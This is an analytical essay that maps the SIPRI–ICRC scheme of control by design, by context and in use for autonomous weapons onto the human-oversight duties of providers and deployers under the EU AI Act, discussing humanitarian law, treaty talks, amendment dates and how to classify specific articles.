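# Control by design, by context and in use, applied to provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

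## Background on autonomous weapons and the EU AI Act

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and much of the discussion is about how much control people need to keep and how they can keep it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the means of control into three types. People can limit what the weapon may do (control by design), limit or change the setting in which it operates (control by context), or supervise it while it runs and intervene (control in use).

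The European Union's AI Act deals with a related problem in civilian life. It is a general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest duties concern systems such as those that help a company choose whom to hire or a bank choose whom to lend to. The Act divides human oversight of these systems between the provider, who designs the system (mainly Article 14), and the deployer, who uses it (mainly Article 26). Sorting those duties by the weapons scheme can show whether the law covers one type of control less fully than the others.

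### How an autonomous weapon works

A close-in weapon system is a gun that defends a warship against missiles. Once the crew switches on its automatic mode, the radar tracks whatever approaches, and a computer compares each object's speed and course with a stored description of an incoming missile, called the "target profile". If an object fits the profile, the gun fires. Crews use the automatic mode because a missile can arrive before a person can decide whether to fire.

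The crew knows what kind of object the gun will fire at, and roughly where. It does not know which object will trigger the gun, when, or at what point in the sky, because that depends on events outside the ship after activation. The gun will fire at anything that fits the profile, even if it is not a missile. Boulanin and colleagues regard it as a core problem with autonomous weapons that the surroundings trigger the force and the user neither chooses nor knows the specific target, time or place.

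An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), updated in 2026, classifies landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because no person picks the victim. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that recommends targets to a human.

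Militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons under narrow conditions. The targets are typically missiles, radars or warships. Civilians are usually absent, or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator watches almost all of them in real time and can step in. The ICRC worries that militaries are now loosening these conditions.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of the user

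International humanitarian law governs how parties fight in an armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians, such as verifying a target or calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

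All of this requires judgement about particular circumstances, and in the ICRC's view a human has to make that judgement. A commander who picks a target can judge that one strike, but one who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This seems manageable for a ship's gun on the open sea, but it looks close to hopeless for a weapon that targets lorries around a town for a week. A lorry is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, which cannot be determined from its shape.

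The ICRC concludes that a commander can make such a judgement in advance only if both the weapon and its surroundings are strictly constrained. This is the legal reason for wanting more than a person monitoring the weapon on a screen.

### The standing of the 2020 report

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, is an independent institute that researches conflict, arms control and disarmament. The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation that protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes humanitarian law. They held a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Four authors based the SIPRI–ICRC report on the workshop's discussions and some further research, with funding from the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries.

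The report is expert advice and has no legal force. Boulanin and colleagues state that the views are their own, not the official position of SIPRI, the ICRC or the funders. They wrote mainly for government decision makers and closed with five recommendations, which do not bind states. If a duty in the AI Act falls short of the scheme, that is therefore not a legal breach. Readers can use the scheme to identify a missing control, but they still have to argue that the Act should require it.

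### Where the weapons talks stand

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. In 2019 their expert group affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The group could not agree on what type and degree of human involvement this requires in practice, a question the SIPRI–ICRC report addresses.

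The ICRC now asks for a treaty. In its position paper, it proposes that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, as well as those that target human beings. For all others, it proposes effective human supervision and limits on the type of target, on duration, area and scale, and on use where civilians are present. These measures clearly resemble the 2020 controls. On 28 August 2026, the ICRC (2026) added a working paper on the critical elements that a legally binding instrument should include.

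States have gone less far. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. They chose that word because some countries had objected to "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the Convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and Russia and the United States want fewer constraints. The rules that emerge by 2028 could be binding or optional, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

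### The vocabulary of the AI Act

The AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and its duties start to apply in stages. The European Parliament and the Council later amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, with an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment.

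The other basic terms are easiest to follow through a single case, here a company that sells credit-scoring software to a bank.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | A system in a class to which the Act's strictest design and use duties apply | Software that scores people who apply for a loan |
| Provider | Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name | The company that sells the software |
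| Deployer | An organisation or person using a system under its authority, other than for personal non-professional activity | The bank that scores its applicants |
| Intended purpose | The use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use | Scoring private applicants for consumer loans in one country |
| Instructions for use | The information that the provider gives the deployer, in particular on intended purpose and proper use | A manual listing the data to enter and the loans that the score does not fit |
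| Conformity assessment | The process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | The company's check of the software against those requirements before the first sale |

Article 6 and the two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. The 2026 amendment added to Article 6 that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The other five definitions in the table come from Article 3. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment left these definitions unchanged.

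Under the EU AI Act, the provider sets a system's intended purpose in its sales material and technical documentation as well as in the manual. A brochure that recommends scoring software for small-business loans could therefore widen the software's intended purpose. One organisation can also be both provider and deployer. A bank that builds scoring software for itself, under its own name, holds both roles because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

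The makers of most Annex III systems, such as credit-scoring software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Among the uses in that annex, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance.

### The military exclusion

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the Union only for those purposes.

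The Act excludes AI systems only in so far as their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, so a company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a hospital must still comply with the Act for the hospital. The ship's gun is entirely outside the Act, as is every other weapon of the kind that the SIPRI–ICRC report discusses. Applying the report's scheme to the Act is therefore an analogy.

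### When the duties start to apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in products regulated under Annex I. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The new dates cover Articles 14 and 26, so as of December 2026 neither article binds anyone, and there is no enforcement record to judge them by.

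The legislators explained the delay in the recitals, which precede the articles. Technical standards were late. When a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to conform. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what a requirement such as human oversight means for its design. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures on which the Act relies. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

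The argument about standards applies mainly to providers. A bank hardly needs a harmonised standard to put a competent person in charge of its scoring software. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so it would have made little sense to start deployers' duties before providers had to write proper instructions.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the first unit of a given type and model met that date, later units are exempt too. For example, if the credit-scoring company makes its first lawful sale in November 2027, it can still sell the same software to new banks in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers,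 so on the wording of the article those banks would have no duties under Article 26 either. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender with an unchanged system has no deadline, which seems a weak point in a law about software that companies may use for many years.

### What the amendment left alone

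The amending regulation did not change the wording of Article 13, on instructions for use, or of Articles 14 and 26. Its 43 numbered changes follow the order of the Act's articles, with none between Articles 11 and 17 or between Articles 25 and 27. Analyses of these three articles from before July 2026 therefore still describe the current text, though the dates they give are wrong.

A new Article 2(13) changes the reach of the two oversight articles differently. It requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit certain duties for AI in regulated products because the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit the duties in Article 14 this way, but not those in Article 26.

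For machinery, the effect is the opposite. The legislators removed machines from the Act's direct high-risk regime and told the Commission to add requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's design rules, including Article 14, and a few further provider duties. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so a factory that runs an AI-controlled machine will not take on the AI Act's deployer duties by this route, though other workplace law may impose duties on it.

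The European Union also added Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The amendment sets no date for this guidance.

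## How SIPRI and the ICRC divide human control over weapons

Boulanin and colleagues start from what users of an autonomous weapon must be able to do. They define users as everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, including planners at headquarters as well as operators at consoles. They set two requirements for these users, and the three types of control are ways of meeting them.

### The two requirements

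Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the specific place where they use it, so they need to understand both the weapon and its surroundings. They don't need an engineer's knowledge of the software, but they must be able to predict the weapon's behavior and its likely consequences.

Users must also exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack, which means having effective influence over how the weapon functions during it. The reasons for this include the law of armed conflict and moral responsibility, since somebody must be able to give reasons for the use of force and answer for the consequences.

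A weapon's user can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose a weapon reliably destroys every vehicle that enters a valley, and a commander leaves it switched on and unattended for a month. The commander knows well enough what the weapon will do but makes no judgement about any particular attack. An operator who thinks carefully about each strike, but whose weapon often hits something other than the target, has the reverse problem.

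How long a user's judgement has to remain valid depends on when an attack begins, which experts disagree about. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not yet found it. On this reading, users' assumptions have to stay true from activation until the attack ends. They can easily become false in that time, for example if enemy soldiers leave a house and it stops being a military objective.

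Even a program with fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y" can have unpredictable effects, because the consequences of its actions depend on who is nearby. Machine learning adds more uncertainty, since users may not understand why the software reacts as it does.

### The three types of control

Control by design limits what the weapon may do, starting with what it may target. Missiles and warships are military by nature, so a user can reasonably assume that they will still be lawful targets when the weapon fires, but a bridge is a lawful target only in some circumstances, so that assumption is unsafe. Engineers can build a target profile from heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signals or images. A narrow profile will match fewer of the wrong objects, though it still describes only physical features. Programmers can also add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals,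 if somebody has already mapped them.

Other limits concern space, time and force. Users can confine the weapon to an area, fix it in place or activate it only briefly. To limit its effects, they need to know, for instance, what munitions it can deliver and how many. Fail-safes make the weapon stop, return to a set area or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries.

Control by context means controlling the setting in which a weapon is used. Users can choose a place with no civilians, or keep civilians out for as long as the weapon is active. At sea and in the air, this usually means declaring an exclusion zone and enforcing it. On land, it can mean putting up physical barriers with warning signs or voice warnings. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such measures can remove enough of the risk in towns and other places where civilians often go. Commanders also keep their legal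 duties when barriers are in place.

Control by design and control by context overlap. The SIPRI–ICRC report lists limits on area and duration under the weapon's parameters in one chapter and under the environment in another, and it acknowledges the overlap. A practical way to sort such measures is by what they act on. Software that keeps a drone inside a square on the map restricts the drone, so it is control by design. Choosing an empty square, or fencing it off, concerns the setting, so it is control by context.

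Control in use works through a person who supervises the weapon and can intervene. It has two degrees. A human "in the loop" directly controls the selection of targets and the use of force, so the weapon is remote-controlled and not autonomous. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can act by itself, and can authorise or veto an attack, override the targeting, abort the task or switch the weapon off.

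Whether the supervisor has any real control depends on the information they receive, how quickly the weapon responds, their training and the time they have to act. A video link shows the surroundings of a target, while a radar screen may show only a moving symbol. The delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. People are also poor at watching machines for long periods. If a person rubber-stamps the software's choice of target, Boulanin and colleagues consider that the weapon could in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

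Deactivation can be either control by design or control in use. A fail-safe that shuts a weapon down when it leaves its area is control by design. If a supervisor notices that the weapon has left its area and shuts it down, that is control in use.

### Three types at three moments

The type of a control is separate from when people apply it. In 2018, the UN expert group listed the phases of a weapon's life, from early study through development, acquisition, deployment and use to an assessment afterwards. Boulanin and colleagues object to treating these phases as a sequence of equally important steps. They argue that people first have to work out what control users will need in the specific attack, because this determines what to do in the earlier phases.

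One of their figures combines the three types with the stages of design, deployment and use. Deployment runs from user training and standard procedures to mission planning. Use runs from activation until the attack ends.

"By design", "by context" and "in use" refer to types of control, not stages. A stop button is control in use because it works through a person. But before an operator can press it during use, engineers have to build it during design, and planners have to decide during deployment who may press it. Similarly, a time limit is control by design even if a commander sets it an hour before launch.

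The figure contains two lists of measures for control by design, one for control by context and three for control in use. The table arranges them by the moment their wording implies.

| Type | In design | In deployment | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by design (weapon parameters) | Limit the target type and profile; let users control area and duration; build in fail-safes | Set the limits on area, duration, targets and the application of force | No separate measure; the limits already set continue to apply |
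| Control by context (environment) | No separate measure | Prepare exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | Keep track of the surroundings; keep protected people and objects out; enforce the zone |
| Control in use (human–machine interaction) | Build the means to supervise, intervene and deactivate | Train users; set the terms for supervision, intervention and deactivation | Supervise; veto, take back control or deactivate |

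Some of these placements are a matter of interpretation. The single list for control by context appears here under both deployment and use, because people normally set up an exclusion zone before an operation and enforce it throughout. The figure groups training with building the supervision mechanism, but the report's text puts training under deployment, which seems more natural.

Control by context has no measure of its own in design, which makes sense because designers cannot fence off a battlefield. They still affect it indirectly. Boulanin and colleagues want designers to anticipate where and how people will use the weapon, since this shows which limits to build in and what kind of interface the operator needs. The most basic requirement is that users can restrict the weapon's parameters themselves. If engineers leave out an adjustable time limit, commanders cannot set one later. Legal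 reviews and user trials before deployment can reveal such gaps.

Control in use can disappear without any redesign. The ICRC (2021) warned that many remote-controlled weapons can already identify, track or select targets by themselves. A software upgrade, or even a change in military doctrine, would be enough for them to fire without a person's decision.

### What decides the mix

The experts at the 2019 workshop tried out the three types on fictional but realistic cases on land, at sea and in the air. They found no combination that suits every situation. What users need depends on the weapon, the environment and the users themselves.

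The relevant variables for the weapon are its type of target, effects, mobility, sensors, complexity and duration of operation. For the environment, they are how well users can predict, observe and control it, and whether an adversary can interfere. The relevant variables for users are what they can physically and mentally manage, how well they understand the system and how they divide the work. Several supervisors can check one another, but it can also become unclear who is in charge.

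These variables lead to a rule that when one type of control is weak or hard to apply, the others must compensate. If an enemy can jam the radio link, supervision may fail at any moment, so the weapon needs a narrower range of targets and a reliable fail-safe. When a ship faces many missiles, no human can assess each one in time, so its crew has to rely on strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. A weapon that operates for a long time needs tight limits of every kind, because more can change while it is active and its supervisor's attention will fade.

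Weapons aimed at people allow few such trade-offs, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and no target profile or fence will reliably account for that. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think these weapons are likely to need closer human involvement in all circumstances, perhaps even remote control. They accept that a weapon aimed at objects might operate without a supervisor in some narrow cases, if the other controls make it certain enough that no protected person is at risk.

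This exception doesn't fit well with their statement that users need to combine all three types in "all foreseeable scenarios". Elsewhere they write "most foreseeable circumstances", which is probably the better reading. A missing type of control is then a reason to examine the other two closely, but it doesn't by itself prove that control has failed.

One type of control can compensate for another only if users still have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and keep their agency in the decision to use force. Boulanin and colleagues offer no way to calculate how much compensation is enough, such as how large an exclusion zone would make up for a lost video link. Their scheme helps people ask the right questions about a weapon, but people must still judge whether the answers are good enough.

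### Air defence and landmines

Air defence, such as the warship's gun, is the clearest example of all three types working together. The crew relies on the target profile and also decides where, when and for how long the weapon may fire. The military uses radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out of the area while the weapon is active. Supervisors watch the weapon and can increase or reduce their control as the situation requires.

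Controls also compensate for one another here. When a supervisor has less time to veto a shot, control depends more on the target profile and on the airspace being empty. The combination can still fail. Air-defence crews have shot down a civilian airliner and friendly forces, partly because of how people interact with automated systems.

Landmines, which Boulanin and colleagues also discuss, are at the other extreme. Nobody can supervise a mine after laying it, so there is no control in use. Control by design is also minimal in a simple pressure mine, which reacts to weight and can stay live for years. Armies therefore relied on control by context, putting up warning signs and landmarks and fencing off mined areas.

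These measures failed to protect civilians, and the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Fences and warnings can still be useful, and militaries use comparable measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defence. They probably failed with anti-personnel mines because so much depended on them. A fence around a minefield has to last as long as the danger does, and someone has to maintain it after the soldiers have left. An exclusion zone around a warship only has to work while the gun is active, and the crew is there to enforce it.

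### Whether better technology could replace the other controls

Boulanin and colleagues quote the ICRC's March 2019 statement to the UN expert group, which argued that human control at the development stage alone "will not be sufficient" to ensure that attacks are lawful, because real operational environments vary and are unpredictable. In the ICRC's view, good engineering therefore does not remove the need for users to control a weapon's surroundings or watch it.

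The ICRC called this "control in design", meaning control during development. Control by design differs slightly because it also includes limits that a commander sets just before an attack. But Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about control by design. They find it difficult to see how limits on a weapon's parameters alone could be enough, given how dynamic and complex most combat is.

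Some experts at the workshop took the opposite, technology-oriented view. They argued that engineers might one day program weapons to cope with changing and complicated situations. The only limit on autonomy would then be technical. The more sophisticated the weapon, the more tasks people could assign to it and the less they would have to control it during an attack. Once users had properly chosen such a weapon for a particular attack, they would only need to take all feasible precautions against harming civilians.

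Opponents of the technology-oriented camp replied that the law requires people to make the judgements, however good the machine is. Both camps nevertheless agreed that users should, at a minimum, apply all three types of control. The technology-oriented camp sees this as a response to technical shortcomings that may disappear, while its opponents see it as permanent.

A year later, SIPRI examined the underlying disagreement in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021). Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two ways of reading the law. Under the first, the law is concerned only with effects, so militaries can use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires human beings to do the evaluating. The researchers found that the law does not specify in general how much human involvement it requires, and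 they asked states to clarify their views.

The central question seems to be whether only a weapon's effects matter. If so, the case for human control is empirical and could weaken as technology improves. Part of it already has. The 2020 report illustrated the limits of machine vision with an example from 2012, a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank that software could not understand. Current AI models can explain jokes of this kind. The argument from changing circumstances holds up better, because a commander cannot know at activation what will happen later. But a proponent of the technology could answer that a capable weapon would detect the change and not fire. The dispute would then be about whether a machine's assessment can count as the judgement that the law requires, rather than about engineering.

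The ICRC also objects to proponents asking whether autonomous weapons would comply with the law better than humans do. In its view, humans use the weapon in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who choose their specific targets and people who do not. It argues that accuracy falls when users do not choose the targets, because they know less about what the weapon will strike. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle what happens in practice. The United States has argued that a more accurate autonomous weapon with a smaller warhead could endanger fewer civilians in a populated area than a conventional one.

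### Later versions of the scheme

The 2020 SIPRI and ICRC report left open whether its controls should become binding rules, standards or best practice. The ICRC also left this open until May 2021, when it called for binding rules. Its proposed limits split control by design into limits on targets and limits on duration, area and scale, but keep control by context and control in use much as they were.

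The more important change was that the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. Under these bans, fencing off the area or supervising the weapon would not make it acceptable. The 2020 report had raised serious concerns about both kinds of weapon but mostly treated them as reasons for stricter controls.

In SIPRI's 2021 report, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac instead set out three conditions for respecting the law: people must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, administer its operation and trace what happened back to the humans responsible. The three types of control from the 2020 report come under administering the weapon, as ways to limit it. Tracing is the main addition. The 2020 report mentioned accountability as a purpose of human judgement, but none of its three types of control provides a way to establish afterwards who decided what. The 2021 report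 suggests a paper trail for the chain of decisions and on-board recorders that store sensor data, communications and decisions.

In January 2024, SIPRI brought together 22 experts to test where the limits on autonomous weapons should lie. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) reports the results. The experts assessed two fictional loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area in search of a target. For each situation, they filled in a form listing possible control measures under almost the same three headings as in 2020.

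One of the munitions searched for tanks for up to two hours over 20 square kilometres, and an operator could not intervene once communications were cut. Most participants tolerated this as long as there were no civilians in the area. A version that used machine learning recognised its targets with 95% accuracy instead of 85%, but was harder to understand. About half the participants rejected it outright for that reason, while the other half thought that strict limits on time and area could make up for the loss of predictability.

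Bruun draws a rough version of the compensation rule from these discussions. If the weapon, the target or the environment is unpredictable, the other two have to be predictable enough to offset it. Most participants found the use problematic, if not impermissible, when more than one was unpredictable. This version is easier to apply than the 2020 one, but it rests on a single exercise with invited experts, most of them lawyers. The participants also disagreed about almost every categorical ban. They came closest to agreeing on a ban on weapons that keep learning to recognise targets after activation, because users could not reasonably anticipate what such a weapon would do.

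The participants found it easier to agree on what people should know and do. Users should understand what conditions trigger the weapon, how often it fails and how civilians move in the wider area. Most participants also held that responsibility extends beyond the end user to programmers, the people who label training data and the officials who buy the weapon. Bruun concludes that states need institutional measures to clarify who is responsible for what, for example by specifying what developers must know about the environment where others will use the weapon.

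## Whether the weapons framework can be applied to the AI Act

Boulanin and colleagues wrote only about weapons, and their report came out in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Anyone who uses their framework to classify the Act's duties therefore has to show that it also makes sense for systems that are not weapons, such as credit-scoring software.

### Who has compared the two fields

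Researchers already apply the phrase "meaningful human control" to civilian AI, including recruitment software, surgical robots and self-driving cars. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso et al., 2024) traces the phrase to a British campaign group that promoted it in the weapons debate from 2013. One premise behind it was that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal is not really in control. Abbink and colleagues add that different uses need different kinds of control, and that people can overrate control, since a self-driving car, for example, never drives drunk.

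In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) draw lessons from weapons and surgical robots for AI in courts. They think the comparison works even though court software uses no physical force, because judicial decisions by definition affect people's legal rights. In their view, human control over weapons should ensure that attacks are lawful, that somebody is responsible for any harm, and that a human makes the decisions that affect people's rights. The same aims seem to apply to a refused loan.

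*Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence* (Kowalczewska, 2024) offers the closest comparison, between the AI Act and the UN weapons talks. Both the Act and several proposals in the talks ban some systems outright and require human oversight of other risky ones. Kowalczewska attributes the Act's military exclusion mainly to the division of powers between the EU and its member states, rather than to a difference in ethics. If that is right, the exclusion is no reason to reject the analogy.

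Kowalczewska also describes a 2022 proposal from seven European states, six of them EU members. It provides for testing and legal review during development, limits on targets, area and time in deployment, and human decisions on force during use. The six EU governments therefore already accept that, for weapons, control is needed at several stages.

None of these works sorts the Act's duties by the three SIPRI–ICRC types of control. The results of doing so depend on how well the analogy with weapons holds.

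Conclusions about the Act depend partly on which scheme is used. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes only two forms of control over weapons, control by design and a last-resort "finger on the button". That scheme has no category for control by context, so nobody using it could conclude that the Act neglects such control. The SIPRI–ICRC scheme does include the category. The Act already refers to context in its definition of intended purpose and in Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to match the context of use. This weakens the possible objection that the SIPRI–ICRC scheme brings in a category which product law doesn't need.

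### Software that only recommends

A bank's software might only give a score to a loan officer, who then decides whether to lend. The ICRC doesn't count software that recommends targets as an autonomous weapon, so one could argue that the weapons framework doesn't fit systems that only advise.

The reply is that advice can also displace judgement. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), a post on an international law blog, argues this about targeting software. If software produces the target profile, operators may be unable to get from it the information they need to judge whether the target is lawful, and their approval then becomes a "nominal input".

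*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes a similar point about civilian law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to call for a human in the loop, but someone who rubber-stamps the output provides no meaningful oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A supervisor who monitors the system may therefore protect people better than a nominal decision maker. The scheme thus also applies to advisory systems, if one considers what the human can actually do.

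### Separate firms instead of one chain of command

The people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack belong to one chain of command. Private companies often build the weapon, but the armed forces can set its technical requirements, test it and review its legality before they use it. An article in Just Security describes commanders as a crucial link between design and deployment, because they decide whether to deploy a system and under what conditions.

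A bank and its software supplier have nobody in that position. The bank often buys a finished product, and neither firm can give the other orders. The difference mostly disappears if the bank builds the software itself.

The principle that control during development cannot replace control at the point of use applies fairly easily to the AI Act, since the supplier never sees the loan applicants. It is a useful corrective because, as Kowalczewska observes, the AI Act focuses more on providers, while the weapons debate focuses more on commanders.

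The weapons framework assumes that somebody has the authority to fill a gap in control, and that assumption needs adjusting for the AI Act. Under Article 14(3), a provider can meet the oversight requirement by building measures into the system, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources for this. Each firm could therefore believe it had done its part while the control was still missing. Anyone applying the framework has to ask, for every duty, which firm owes it and whether that firm has what it needs from the other.

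### Systems that exist to assess people

Control by context often means keeping civilians away from a weapon, but a bank cannot keep loan applicants away from software meant to score them. This is probably the most damaging difference, because it directly affects one of the framework's three types of control.

Keeping people out of a danger area makes literal sense for some high-risk systems in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic and electricity supply.

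The closest military equivalent of an AI system that assesses people is a weapon aimed at people, for which Boulanin and colleagues want closer human involvement. They quote Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, who objected that letting machines decide when to use force against humans turns people into "zeros and ones". An applicant whom a bank rejects because of a score might feel much the same, though far less is at stake. The greater reliance on control in use therefore applies to these AI systems too.

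Control by context needs a new aim, to keep the software away from decisions it is not fit to make. If the provider tested its software mainly on salaried employees, the bank could leave self-employed applicants out of the scoring or use the software only for small loans. The provider's instructions for use can help the bank set such limits, since Article 13(3) requires them to include, when appropriate, the system's performance for the groups on whom it is meant to be used.

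This kind of limit can harm the people it leaves out, which an exclusion zone usually does not. A civilian who stays out of the zone is safer, but an applicant left out of the scoring may not get a loan. The bank needs another way to handle these applications, such as having a loan officer decide them from the file.

### Continuing use instead of single attacks

Several central rules of the law of war apply to attacks, which have a beginning and an end. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary".

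The AI Act regulates a product before sale, through the conformity assessment, and then for as long as it is in use. A bank, for example, might use the same software to score 100,000 people over five years.

The Act sometimes deals with individual cases. Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to override it. But outside a few areas such as biometric identification, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to judge every case.

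The worry about outdated assumptions also applies to civilian systems, and is arguably greater for them. A commander's assumptions have to hold for the length of an attack, often only hours, while a bank's have to hold for years, during which unemployment may rise or people may start borrowing for different reasons.

Applying the weapons framework to the AI Act requires replacing the attack with a particular use, meaning one deployer using one system for one purpose under stated conditions. The questions are then whether the deployer could be reasonably certain of the system's effects under those conditions, and whether anyone would notice if the conditions changed. A use has no equivalent to the end of an attack, so a fixed review date has to serve instead.

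### Decisions that people can appeal

There is some merit in the argument that the Act can manage with weaker control beforehand, because a bank can reconsider a refusal but nobody can undo a missile strike. Article 14(4)(d) also requires that the overseer can reverse the system's output.

Applicants rarely know that something has gone wrong. Article 86 entitles some of them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new decision. It covers most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but the authority uses complaints to guide its supervision and doesn't rehear the case. Other laws may offer an appeal.

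Some harm is also permanent. By the time a rejected job applicant wins a complaint, the employer may have hired someone else. A patient can die if a medical device misses a tumour.

The weapons framework's principle that people need more control in advance when harm is harder to reverse also applies to the AI Act. For the Act, control in use should include later correction, but only if the affected person can get it in time to make a difference.

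With these changes, the three types of control can serve as categories for civilian duties. The thresholds from the law of war don't transfer, because we can't work out how accurate a credit score should be from how certain a commander must be before an attack.

### How to sort a duty

For each duty in turn, the procedure is to establish what the duty constrains, when it applies, and who owes it.

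The answer to the first question determines the layer. A duty that constrains the system is control by design, one that constrains the setting is control by context, and one that concerns the interaction between people and the system is control in use. The other two answers help assess whether the duty reaches the right firm at the right time. If a paragraph contains several duties, it is best to separate them first.

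Article 14 belongs mainly to control in use because its purpose is to let people supervise the system and stop it, even though the provider has to comply with it during design. Putting all provider duties under control by design and all deployer duties under control in use would therefore misclassify it. It would also leave control by context empty, whatever the Act contained.

| Duty | What it constrains | When it applies | Who owes it | Layer |
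|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4): make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | The system | Mainly in design | Provider | Control by design |
| Article 26(2): assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The interaction | In deployment | Deployer | Control in use |
| Article 26(1): take measures to ensure use in accordance with the instructions | The setting and the interaction | In deployment and in use | Deployer | Control by context and control in use |

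Article 26(1) falls in two layers because it requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which must include both the intended purpose and the human oversight measures. If the instructions limit the software to consumer loans in one country, following them restricts where and for what the software is used. If they also tell loan officers to check every score near the cut-off, following them governs how the officers interact with the software. The duty needs a separate assessment in each layer, since instructions can be precise about oversight and vague about the setting.

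### Four tests for a thin layer

Sorting duties into layers shows where each one belongs, but not how much it achieves. The rest of the assessment applies four tests to every layer: whether a duty exists, whom it binds, whether anyone can check compliance, and what penalty follows a breach. A layer can be weak on any of these tests, but one weak duty doesn't make the whole layer weak if another duty covers the same issue.

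A duty exists only if the Act requires something. Article 15(4), for example, requires the provider to make the system resilient, but lists backup or fail-safe plans only as a way that robustness "may" be achieved, so the provider doesn't have to install a fail-safe.

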